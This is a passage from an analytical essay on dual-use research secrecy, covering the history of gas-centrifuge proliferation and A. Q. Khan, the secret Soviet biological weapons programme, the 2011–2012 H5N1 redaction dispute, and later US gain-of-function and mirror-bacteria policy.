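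New programmes followed in Israel and France around 1960, China in 1961, Australia in 1965, Sweden in 1971, Italy and India in 1972, Japan in 1973 and Brazil in 1979. Kemp says almost all of them based their research on the reports Washington had released. The governments had their own motives. Many wanted to stop depending on the United States for reactor fuel, and Kemp thinks most also wanted the option of a bomb.

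### Small teams

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. For that study he examined 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He thinks technology was once a real barrier, but that the barrier faded during the 1970s and 1980s.

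According to his chapter of the same year, 20 countries have acquired centrifuges, and 17 of them began with small, simple machines. Fourteen developed these machines without foreign assistance to a level suitable for making weapons. On average, a programme took 25 months, give or take 11, to develop a machine ready for mass production. The American and British teams that started in 1960 never had more than 15 technical staff each, and they took about 15 months. Australia was the slowest, at almost six years, but its team never had more than six people.

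These results support Independence, the premise that secret programmes advance whatever others publish, less strongly than they appear to. By "foreign assistance" Kemp means things like purchased parts, smuggled drawings and visiting engineers, so a country that worked from Zippe's published reports counts as having had no help. The American team of 1960 drew on the Soviet design, and the United States gave Britain the technology in the year the British team began. Kemp's history shows that a competent group could build a working machine from a written description without a foreign expert present, but not that the group could have built it without the description.

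The history of the gas centrifuge makes it hard to call any programme independent. Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *More centrifuge history* (2012) discusses the historian John Krige's research on how an Austrian's work in the Soviet Union passed through the United States and Britain to a joint British, German and Dutch company. The post notes that the origin of any given part of a design can be hard to trace.

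### Khan and his customers

That company was Urenco. In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist with a new doctorate, took a job at a subcontractor of its Dutch partner, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The gentlemen's agreement had been in force for more than ten years, and the work was secret. *Part 1* (2021), an account of the affair based on archives, describes how poorly that secrecy was enforced. Khan's employers let him take documents home to translate. Staff saw him in the production area with a writing pad, and he asked colleagues to photograph centrifuge drawings for him. His employers removed him from centrifuge work in 1975.

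The Acronym Institute says Khan went back to Pakistan with stolen designs and, "perhaps more importantly", a list of 100 companies that supplied parts and materials. Burr also thinks espionage was not enough, because Pakistan still needed secret purchasing networks to get the equipment. Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Kemp thinks the theft probably slowed Pakistan down, although people usually tell the story to show how much it helped. The drawings were of an advanced machine that was very hard to make, and they lacked specifications from which Pakistani engineers could have seen the difficulty. The engineers had to make so many compromises that their version performed worse than the simple machines other countries had developed by themselves. Khan's customers then received the same troublesome design, again with information missing. Soviet physicists had similarly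 lost years following an American idea for the hydrogen bomb that did not work. Buying from Khan also made a programme easier to discover, because intelligence agencies were watching him.

Other specialists think these countries had little choice. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* holds that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea relied on illicit purchases because they could not make centrifuges by themselves. According to exportcontrols.info's *Preventing Illegal Exports*, the leaders of Iraq's programme realised early that they needed foreign help. *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related* describes extensive technical data and training that Libya received from a Swiss family with ties to Khan.

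Kemp replies that Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya all had their own programmes before they found foreign suppliers. A government that can buy a shortcut will often do so even if it could have managed without one. This argument is fair for Pakistan and perhaps Iran, but unconvincing for Libya, which never got a programme to work with or without help. Kemp accepts that Libya, and possibly Iraq, could not organise research well enough, and that denying them technology made this weakness worse. He also accepts that experienced German engineers sped up the programmes in Iraq and South Africa.

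Kemp's average also comes mainly from programmes of the 1960s and 1970s in countries such as Britain, Sweden and Japan. That alone doesn't support a claim about "nearly any country", so he also points to better machine tools, computers and a much larger open literature. His argument is plausible, but the countries for which it matters most mostly chose to buy the technology.

### What was left to hide

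In 1964 Union Carbide estimated how long different countries would need to build a secret plant able to supply one weapon. It made each estimate twice, with and without technical knowledge of American developments. As the National Security Archive reports them, the estimates were:

| Country's level of industry | Examples | Without American knowledge | With American knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | Sweden, Japan, West Germany | 8 years | 5 years |
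| Intermediate | Brazil, India, Israel | about 9 years | about 7 years |
| Low | Egypt, Peru, Pakistan | could not do it alone | about 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

Zippe's reports were public by 1964, so the difference between the columns is presumably what the Commission could still protect by keeping its newer work secret. The difference was three years for an advanced country and two for an intermediate one. For the weakest countries, it helped decide whether they could build a plant at all. These figures are guesses by a contractor, Union Carbide. The advanced countries in Kemp's history developed their machines much faster, but he timed only the machine, while Union Carbide estimated the time for the whole plant. The guess for the weakest group was quite close for Pakistan, which had stolen designs and imported equipment. By the estimate Kemp cites, Pakistan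 could make enough material for one bomb every two years by around 1983, roughly eight years after the theft.

In 1960, Union Carbide had estimated shorter times, five years for an advanced country and six and a half for an intermediate one. By 1964 its engineers had built centrifuges and run them in a cascade. The later estimates may be longer partly because the engineers had learned how much the published papers left out.

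Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch research, had predicted this in the talks of July 1960. He told the Americans that the Germans had published widely on the physics of the machine and on cascades, but that the practical "know-how" was still unpublished and might be the key to restricting the technology. Brazil's experience seemed to support him. It had bought three small German centrifuges, and when a senator asked whether it could copy what it had bought, the Commission's head of classification said that it could not, for "lack of knowledge". British officials were less confident and thought that a country might already be able to make bomb material from the open literature, if it accepted an inefficient process.

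The British were right about the simple Soviet centrifuge, which a team with ordinary workshop skills could learn to build from Zippe's reports by trial and error. Kistemaker was right about the advanced type. Pakistan's engineers had drawings of a better machine than the Soviet one but lacked the experience to build it as designed, and that kind of experience passes between people who have worked on the machine. This is why the German engineers helped Iraq and South Africa more than Khan's papers helped Libya. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp still sees a use for controls on the more advanced centrifuges. But the simple type is enough for a government that wants only a few bombs, so late classification mostly protected the knowledge that such a government needed least.

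Classifying Zippe's reports in 1958 would have done more. West Germany and the Netherlands already had the design from the former prisoners, but Australia, Sweden, Italy, Japan and Brazil would have had to find another source or repeat the Soviet work. That might have delayed them a few years, or longer if a team got stuck where Beams had. But none of those five countries built a bomb. Pakistan built one using centrifuges, starting from drawings that were already secret when Khan took them.

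## The Soviet germ weapons programme behind the 1972 treaty

Unlike the restrictions on nuclear research, the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which use germs or toxins to harm people, animals or crops, depended on a Soviet promise. The Soviet government signed the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. This is the best example for the argument that limits bind only law-abiding countries.

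The standard history is Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen of the programme's former scientists because the official archives are closed. According to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book, Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the programme.

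### A ban without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. He extended the decision to toxins a few months later, a step that Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits to the biologist Matthew Meselson. The United States destroyed its stocks and converted its laboratories without waiting for any other country to do the same. It did not prize the weapons, which an American official later said had not been militarily useful.

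Britain had already given up its own biological weapons and proposed a treaty against them. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, when it negotiated the final text with the United States. In testimony prepared for the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) notes that the British draft had banned research and provided for on-site inspection. The American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions.

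Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring biological weapons. When the Soviet government ratified the treaty, it claimed to have no such weapons, according to lecture slides from the University of Maryland (2013).

That was false in 1975, and the Soviet government was already planning to break the treaty when it signed. According to Leitenberg, the Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing.

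### Biopreparat

The Soviet programme began in 1928 but was making little progress by the late 1960s. Igor Domaradskij, one of its scientists, later said that the military command had considered closing it. The programme then expanded to include genetic engineering, which changes an organism by altering its DNA. As part of the expansion, the government set up Biopreparat in 1973 or 1974, an organisation that looked like a civilian enterprise but answered to a directorate of the General Staff. The defence ministry kept its own institutes, and the ministries of health and agriculture ran others.

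Estimates of the programme's size vary with what people count. Leitenberg gives 40 to 50 research, development and production sites for the whole programme, while the University of Maryland slides list five main institutes and 40 other facilities for Biopreparat alone. Common estimates of Biopreparat's staff range from 30,000 to 40,000. A review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas gives a figure of up to 65,000 people employed between 1928 and 1992.

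Most of these people were not supposed to know what they were working on. The University of Maryland slides describe a system of cover stories, which officials called legends. Local people heard that an institute did civilian work, and about 15% of its work was. Staff with more access heard that it was developing defences against germ weapons. Only those with the highest clearance officially knew that the work was offensive. At Vector, a large institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance. Domaradskij thought any adult would have guessed that the work was offensive.

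Some scientists may have been deceived at first. According to an obituary in The Guardian (2001), the defence ministry offered Vladimir Pasechnik his own laboratory in 1974. It gave him an unlimited equipment budget and let him recruit 400 of the best scientists, supposedly so that Soviet microbiology could compete with the West. He realised what the laboratory was for only after it was running.

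Scientists at the military institutes knew about the treaty, but their superiors told them the United States was cheating. Biopreparat's scientists say nobody told them about the treaty. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, reported that the treaty had come into force but did not print the provisions setting out what it banned and what governments had to destroy.

### How the secret came out

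In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk after spores escaped from a military plant. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American governments protested six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats answered that the protests were harming the treaty or the improvement in relations between the two countries. The Americans had no right to inspect the plant, so they could not settle the matter. Their intelligence was little help. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, judged that in the 1970s it was "meager and often of dubious value".

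Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989, gave the first detailed account of Biopreparat. Most accounts date his defection to October, though Zilinskas has put it in March. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, traces what happened next using documents kept by a Central Committee official. On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow. The next day the Politburo member responsible for military industry sent Gorbachev a memorandum about the programme but left out some of the facts.

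Soviet officials kept denying the allegations. Kanatjan Alibekov, the deputy head of Biopreparat, brought Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, a draft reply to the protest. Karpov told him he knew "that none of what is written here is true". In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. According to Leitenberg, American and British leaders and officials pressed Soviet leaders to close the programme as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success.

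Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and had broken the treaty. He ordered it to stop but never dismissed the officers who ran it, as he had promised to do. Russia also agreed to let American and British experts into its military institutes, but then dragged out the talks until they collapsed. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that under Vladimir Putin, Russia withdrew the admission and now says all the work was defensive. According to the *Russia Biological Overview* from NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, Western officials still doubt that Russia complies with the treaty.

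### What the programme took from American publications

What others published influenced the secret Soviet programme. After the war Theodor Rosebury, who had headed a laboratory in the American programme, published a long article and then a book on germ warfare. The University of Maryland slides compare his role to that of the Smyth report on the atomic bomb. Some Soviet scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed said Rosebury's writings were the main reason their government strengthened its programme in the 1950s.

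That may give Rosebury too much credit. In 1945 the Red Army captured staff from Japan's germ warfare unit in Manchuria and learned about its work by interrogating them. The Soviet government also found out soon after the war that the United States, Britain and Canada had a joint programme, and this could have persuaded it without Rosebury.

The evidence of copying is stronger for the weapons themselves. The US Defense Department released technical details of its germ munitions in the early 1960s and again in the early 1970s. The Federation of American Scientists reports that one Soviet munition closely resembled an American design from these documents. In 2001 the American government reclassified many of its old reports, but some had been circulating for more than 35 years and it could not get the copies back. The United States had already had the same problem with Zippe's centrifuge reports.

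Leitenberg also finds that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one already visible in the American programme before 1969, though with newer techniques. So close a match suggests that the Soviets took much of their agenda from the American programme, even after the Americans had abandoned it. However, they might have thought of these aims themselves, since anyone trying to improve a germ weapon would want some of the same things.

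### Ovchinnikov and the new biology

The techniques came from civilian science. In 1968 the Swiss microbiologist Werner Arber discovered enzymes that cut DNA. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford published the first experiments joining DNA from different organisms into what biologists call recombinant DNA.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a Soviet chemist in his thirties and one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers, had many contacts in the West and probably learned about this work from them. By Zilinskas's account, he feared that Soviet biology would fall hopelessly behind and decided that promising weapons was the quickest way to fund it. Former colleagues credit him with saying that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". He could argue that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering to make new germs.

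Much of this story is second-hand. Pasechnik said that Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971, but he knew its contents only from friends. He also said that Ovchinnikov had modelled it on a physicist's 1938 appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons. That date can hardly be right, because fission was unknown until the end of that year. The University of Maryland slides list three other scientists as co-authors of the memorandum. There is also another version of Ovchinnikov's reported remark about drugs and weapons, and Zilinskas does not know whether he made the remark at all.

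The outline is probably still correct. Nearly all the former weapons scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed regarded Ovchinnikov as the most influential advocate of the new programme. In 1985 he told the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg that Brezhnev had personally backed his plan to modernise Soviet biology, though he mentioned only medicine and agriculture. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological weapons, was also a powerful ally of Ovchinnikov. Smirnov needed a reason to keep his programme going, and Brezhnev generally left military decisions to the Ministry of Defence.

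The secret Soviet order to apply biotechnology to weapons came in 1971, before Berg's paper appeared. Aleksandr Baev, whom the slides name as a co-author of the memorandum, later recalled noticing a 1969 paper in *Nature* on isolating bacterial genes and the news that Congress had voted $10 million for genetics research. The Soviet leaders were therefore acting on a forecast about where biology was going. Withholding the recombinant DNA papers of 1972 and 1973 could not have stopped them from starting, although it could have slowed the laboratories they set up.

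Those laboratories badly needed foreign research. From the 1930s the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded first Stalin and then Khrushchev to suppress genetics, and he kept his influence until 1964. Some physics and chemistry institutes hid geneticists on their staff, and one group from Kurchatov's atomic institute later became a leading centre of biology. But Zilinskas writes that most Soviet microbiologists in the early 1970s did not understand molecular biology and knew even less about applying genetic engineering.

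Soviet secrecy made it harder for scientists to catch up. Vitali Goldanski, a member of the Academy of Sciences, complained of "a most powerful hunger for foreign science journals" in technical colleges, according to The Scientist's *Soviet Scientist Raps Secrecy*. The Scientist's *Are Soviet Scientists Publishing Abroad?* found that only 17% of the Soviet articles it surveyed appeared in foreign journals, in both 1984 and 1987. Both articles describe Soviet science in general, and well-funded weapons institutes may have had better libraries.

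By 1990 the programme had tested genetically engineered germs and had them ready for use, but its stockpile contained only unmodified ones. Isolation and the defence ministry's lack of enthusiasm for the new methods may each explain part of the delay, since the ministry's own institutes partly kept to the old methods.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Western biologists also restrained themselves in these years, but by limiting experiments rather than withholding papers. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments that might accidentally create dangerous microbes. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, including several from the Soviet Union, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They replaced the pause with safety rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments.

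The organisers were worried about accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda. Scientists remained free to publish whatever they found. Proposals to withhold biology papers for fear of misuse became prominent much later, especially in disputes over dangerous viruses.

Zilinskas's detailed history of the Soviet decision does not mention the pause, and there is no good evidence that the pause affected Soviet weapons work. The order to use genetic engineering was already three years old in 1974, and Pasechnik was only then being offered his laboratory. A seven-month pause in some kinds of experiment can't have removed much from the literature that his staff would later read. Two possible effects are only guesses. The letter may have shown Soviet readers which experiments Western experts considered most dangerous, and the meeting may have influenced the Soviet programme's safety rules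 for its own genetic research.

### Why Moscow was not reassured

The United States had given up its germ weapons programme openly. It announced the decision, and reporters watched it destroy the weapons. In August 1972 it showed a former weapons laboratory to a Soviet group led by Boris Petrovsky, the minister of health. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial, and a reporter for *Science* wondered whether the Russians suspected that the American weapons work was still going on.

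Many people in the Soviet programme believed, or at least often heard, that the United States was still developing germ weapons. Former scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that KGB officers said so at mandatory briefings but never offered evidence. The usual story was that the Pentagon had moved the work to universities and companies. The story was false but not absurd, because before 1969 the American programme had placed 288 contracts with 73 educational institutions and another 440 with industrial firms.

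American publications could also make the suspicion worse. In 1970 *Military Review*, a US Army journal for officers, ran a lead article about weapons that would harm some ethnic groups more than others. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov must have seen it and that Soviet officers would have read it as policy, since a Soviet journal would hardly have printed such an article without official approval. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals cited Pentagon budget documents as evidence of work on "genetic weapons", whereas Flerov had inferred secret work from a lack of publications.

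American intelligence may have made this worse. From about 1965, the FBI and the US Army used double agents to feed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they added the claim that the United States was secretly continuing its germ weapons programme. The White House and the CIA found out only in 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

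It is uncertain whether the deception changed anything. The Federation of American Scientists' summary of the 2012 book says it may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that it did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. No former official or scientist he spoke to had heard of it, and the available Central Committee documents never mention it. But those documents date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. The operation ended only months before the Central Committee approved the expansion, and its messages would have suited Smirnov's purposes well.

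Sincere fear is not a full explanation, though. Zilinskas thinks the most senior intelligence officers must have known that the American programme had ended, and Soviet spies never found a site where it could have continued. Those who knew had little reason to correct everyone else. Smirnov wanted to keep his programme, Ovchinnikov wanted money for biology, and others saw a chance to gain an advantage now that the Americans had stopped. Openness could reassure only people who received the information and were willing to act on it, and the men deciding the programme's future had reasons to believe the worst.

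Brezhnev may have had a political reason as well. He was improving relations with Washington despite opposition at home, and he reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that "massive military programs" would continue. A secret weapons programme built on Western science would have helped him show that he meant it.

### The treaty and the papers

This history confirms two of the opening premises, Compliance and Defection. The United States kept its promise, while the Soviet Union broke it for about 17 years after the treaty came into force. Outsiders could prove little until a senior scientist defected, and even exposure did not force Gorbachev to close the programme. The objection is right about a ban on research inside a closed state when nobody is entitled to check compliance.

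The 1972 ban had no inspections and failed, but the prospect of inspection had some effect. In November 1986 the Politburo began discussing how to destroy its germ weapons, because it expected a separate treaty on chemical weapons to bring foreign inspectors into Soviet plants. Its members planned to continue the research, and the ministry delayed the destruction for years. Inspectors would probably have found stockpiles and factories more easily than a research project inside a real medical institute. Governments later negotiated an inspection agreement for the biological treaty, but the United States rejected it in 2001.

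The treaty was never meant to restrict the publication of papers, so its failure does not show that withholding them would have been useless. This history contradicts the premise that closed states work independently of research done elsewhere. The Soviet programme took a munition design from American reports and its new methods from Western biology. Its scientists were in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone, able to use the discoveries but not well placed to make them first.

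Keeping the munition reports secret would have done little harm, because few civilians had any use for them. Soviet engineers could probably have designed something similar with more time, so the delay would likely have been modest. Withholding molecular biology research might have delayed the programme much longer, but it would have required secrecy across a field that thousands of people in many countries were using to study disease, and one paper in a foreign journal could have undone it. It would also have delayed only the engineered germs, which never reached the stockpile. The Soviet Union made the weapons it stockpiled with older methods, and by 1972 it was too late to keep those secret.

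## Withholding research on dangerous viruses since 2011

In 2011 the American government asked two teams to remove some details from two finished papers about bird flu. This was a much smaller restriction than keeping Western molecular biology from the Soviet germ weapons programme, which would have required scientists to keep a whole science secret.

People seldom catch the bird flu virus H5N1, but it has killed more than half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 it did not spread easily from person to person, and nobody knew whether it ever could. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison each led a team that altered the virus so it could spread through the air between mammals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, paid for both projects. Fouchier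 announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. His team submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's team submitted one to *Nature*.

### The request to redact

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts that advises the US government, reviewed both papers that autumn. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), its members valued the main result because it showed that H5N1 could become a pandemic threat, but feared that the details would let somebody else make such a virus. They therefore recommended publishing the conclusions without the details. Under the plan, only selected scientists would see the full versions, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*.

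The government passed the request to the journals in December. The request was not binding, and an order might have failed in court. Kraemer and Gostin (2012) explain in *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science* that American courts are most hostile to restrictions imposed before publication, although the government briefly won such an order against *The Progressive*. In 2005 another journal had refused a similar request and printed a paper on a mathematical model of botulism in the milk supply.

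Classification would have given the government clearer authority, but mainly over researchers who hold security clearances. A publisher who lawfully obtains classified material may still have a right to print it. The government could also have made secrecy a condition of its research grants, but that was legally doubtful because a court had already struck down an NIH requirement that Stanford University get approval before publishing early findings on artificial hearts.

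Even a voluntary redaction might not have kept the details secret. The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request federal records. Data that stay at a university usually do not count as federal records, but people can request data from a federal grant once the government has officially cited them to justify a binding rule. Kraemer and Gostin point out that NIH might well cite the H5N1 work when revising its biosecurity policies. To be sure of refusing a request for the missing details, officials would have had to classify them.

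### The reversal

Flu researchers meanwhile announced a voluntary pause in this kind of experiment. According to *H5N1*, an online timeline of the affair, the announcement came on 20 January 2012, and Kawaoka defended his research in a *Nature* commentary five days later.

In February the World Health Organization held a meeting at which the two teams presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. The teams then revised their papers. The board met again in private on 29 and 30 March, read the new versions and heard a classified briefing. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific corrections.

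The members disagreed mainly about whether the altered viruses were both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The majority thought they were not both, so the papers would not help anyone do harm soon. The six in the minority thought that Fouchier's virus was both, and that his paper was "immediately and directly enabling".

They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the results to help health officials recognise dangerous strains in the wild and choose vaccines to stockpile. The minority replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, and that existing surveillance could not detect a fast-spreading flu before it had spread.

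The board told Fouchier to leave out any further information that would allow someone to build a virus that was both lethal and airborne. People often remember the vote as a defeat for redaction, but the board had not rejected withholding in principle. All its members, including the six who lost the vote, wanted a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who needed them, but none existed.

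### A licence to publish

Because Fouchier worked in the Netherlands, the board's advice did not settle whether he could publish. Many Dutch officials wanted to stop the paper but had no law that let them do so. They turned to the European Union's export controls, which cover information as well as goods, and told him he needed a licence to send his manuscript to an American journal. He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

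The controls exempt basic research, and Fouchier claimed the exemption. He weakened his case by saying at other times that the work was meant to help prevent bird flu or find vaccines. In mid-April 2012 he said he would submit the paper without a licence, according to *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012), a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Within days he applied for a licence under protest. The government granted it on 27 April, and *Science* printed the paper in June, nine months after the talk in Malta.

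Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court. A district court sided with the government in September 2013, but an appeals court annulled that ruling in July 2015 because Erasmus had received its licence and so had nothing to sue over. The courts therefore never settled whether the work counted as basic research or whether the government could require a licence for it. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told Arms Control Law that most people assumed scientists still had to apply for one.

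He also described how poorly export law fits scientific papers. An author who published in a Dutch journal might formally need no licence, although anyone abroad could read the article within minutes. It was also unclear whether a scientist needed a licence to give a conference talk or send an email.

### Who was supposed to be kept out

Kawaoka argued that redaction would hamper legitimate scientists without stopping misuse. His claim that it would not stop misuse assumes a capable opponent. The board noted that both teams had used well-known techniques, so a state laboratory with trained virologists, animals and secure rooms could probably have repeated the work once it knew that the result was possible, which Fouchier had announced in Malta. Redaction might have delayed such a laboratory by some months.

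According to Arms Control Law, the board feared weaker actors, such as terrorists or a rogue laboratory researcher. Kawaoka's argument is less convincing about them, because they may not be able to fill in missing steps, or may waste a long time trying. It still has some force, because a group that can't work out the details from published techniques may not be able to carry out the full recipe either. Redaction would have been most useful against the few people who could follow the full recipe but couldn't fill in the missing steps, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. Nobody knows how many such people there were, or whether any of them wanted to start a pandemic.

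States also have less reason to want this weapon. A flu virus that spreads freely would spread back to the country that released it, unless that country had secretly vaccinated its people.

Delaying publication by even a year or two could improve security, even if the details later came out, provided governments used the time to work on vaccines and better surveillance. The minority on the board thought the benefits of publishing would be slow to arrive, so waiting seemed to do little harm. But if surveillance was as poor as they said, a short delay would not have given anyone time to fix it.

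The plan to share full versions with vetted readers was hard to apply to closed states. The health officials who most needed the details worked where H5N1 was circulating in birds, including in China. Including Chinese flu laboratories on the list would have given the papers to institutes run by the Chinese state, but leaving them out would have withheld a warning from people likely to face an outbreak early. The board's majority feared that other countries would see the United States as hoarding information with public health benefits, and would cooperate less in return.

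Someone would also have had to choose who could read the withheld flu papers. The Federation of American Scientists' opinion article *Dual Use Research* asks who decides which scientists count as responsible, and on what grounds. In 1940, Gregory Breit's committee could circulate withheld fission papers because a limited number of physicists needed them and most were about to join the same war effort. Choosing readers would have been harder in 2012, because flu researchers worked for dozens of governments.

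### Would others have gone on?

The voluntary pause is some evidence that researchers in a small field can stop work together. CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research* reports that it lasted a year, until 40 leading flu researchers from around the world declared it over in January 2013. These researchers knew one another's work and wanted to publish in the same journals. A secret laboratory would not have joined the pause, and nobody would have noticed that it was missing.

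Later in 2013, scientists at a state veterinary institute in Harbin, China, published a study of hybrids between H5N1 and a human flu virus. Critics of restraint could fairly cite it to show that such experiments would continue outside the West. But the team published openly in *Science*, an American journal, whereas the argument about closed states predicts secrecy. The study also came after the H5N1 papers were in print and the pause had ended, so it cannot show what the team would have done if other scientists had held back.

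In October 2014, the US government went further and stopped funding experiments that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it adopted a new system of review. By then the debate had shifted from the risk of terrorism to the risk of accidents.

The objection that others will continue the research has more force when the danger is a rival's weapon than when it is a virus escaping from a laboratory. Restraint at home may do nothing to stop a rival, but each laboratory that gives up the experiments removes its own share of the accident risk, whatever the others do. The benefit would be smaller if the work moved to less careful laboratories, which is hard to check because there is no international register of such experiments.

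A funding pause also reaches further than a national law, because it applies wherever the money goes. NIH had funded the work in both Rotterdam and Wisconsin. NIH has no such influence over a laboratory funded entirely by a foreign government.

### From papers to experiments

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), an order on "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a germ or toxin more harmful, with serious consequences for society. Under the order, agencies had to stop funding this research in "countries of concern", such as China, and in any other country without adequate oversight. They also had to stop funding other biological research in those countries if it could reasonably threaten public health or security. Within the United States, agencies had to suspend dangerous gain-of-function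 projects until a new policy was ready. Anyone who broke the rules could lose existing grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

The order allowed 120 days for the new policy, but the policy (United States Government, 2026) is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It replaces the federal rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, which had mostly required extra review for risky experiments on listed germs. The new policy bans federal funding for an experiment on any germ if the experiment seeks, or has a substantial risk of, one of seven outcomes, such as easier spread or resistance to treatment, and serious harm to society could follow. An independent body will review borderline proposals to make sure that the ban does not cover them. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Simon Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who campaigns against such research, interprets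 the ban as covering work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He also notes that most of the seven categories come from a 2004 American report, which had proposed only that institutions review such experiments.

The policy places few limits on publication. Editors "could consider" a stricter review for papers on borderline work, and the government still stresses the importance of sharing results. But researchers whose borderline projects win funding must follow a plan for reducing risk, which can require them to warn a journal before submitting a paper or to limit what they share. If officials used such a condition to keep findings from being published, they would face the constitutional question that Kraemer and Gostin raised in 2012.

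The terms on foreign work are stricter. Agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a country of concern, however harmless. Nor may they fund research in other foreign countries by a person or institution on a list that officials have not yet drawn up. Work done purely on computers is exempt from the general ban, unless a listed party is involved. These rules withdraw American money and, with it, some of the contact through which Americans might learn what Chinese laboratories are doing, but they do not stop Chinese scientists from reading American papers.

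Little is known yet about compliance with the new US policy, which officials planned to put into effect in mid-November 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, remain suspended, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Scientists quoted there object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of dangerous experiments, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, said it was meant to discourage all research into infectious disease.

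Federal policy mostly does not cover privately funded research. Institutions that take federal money must report risky work that others pay for, but the government concedes that it would need a new law to stop such work everywhere in the United States. The government also "encourages" other countries to end this research, but has no way to check whether they do.

### Mirror-image bacteria

A footnote to the policy extends the funding ban to mirror organisms, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed parts and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, and immune systems, which recognise germs partly by shape, might not detect it.

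In December 2024 a group of 38 researchers warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could infect people, animals and plants and multiply unchecked. Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reported that the ability to make them was at least a decade away. The group published a 299-page technical report alongside the article and asked scientists not to pursue work that could lead to mirror bacteria. Some of the signatories, including the geneticist Craig Venter, had worked towards synthetic life. Venter said in JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* that a halt was warranted until scientists understood the risks better.

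Chinese scientists were on both sides, so the disagreement does not divide open countries from closed ones. The signatories included researchers from Tianjin University and from an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shanghai. The best-known dissenter is Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in Hangzhou. Zhu (2025) made his objection in *Nature*, in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, where he asks how close anyone is to making a mirror-image organism. He thinks the risks are exaggerated, according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, also warned against restricting research too early.

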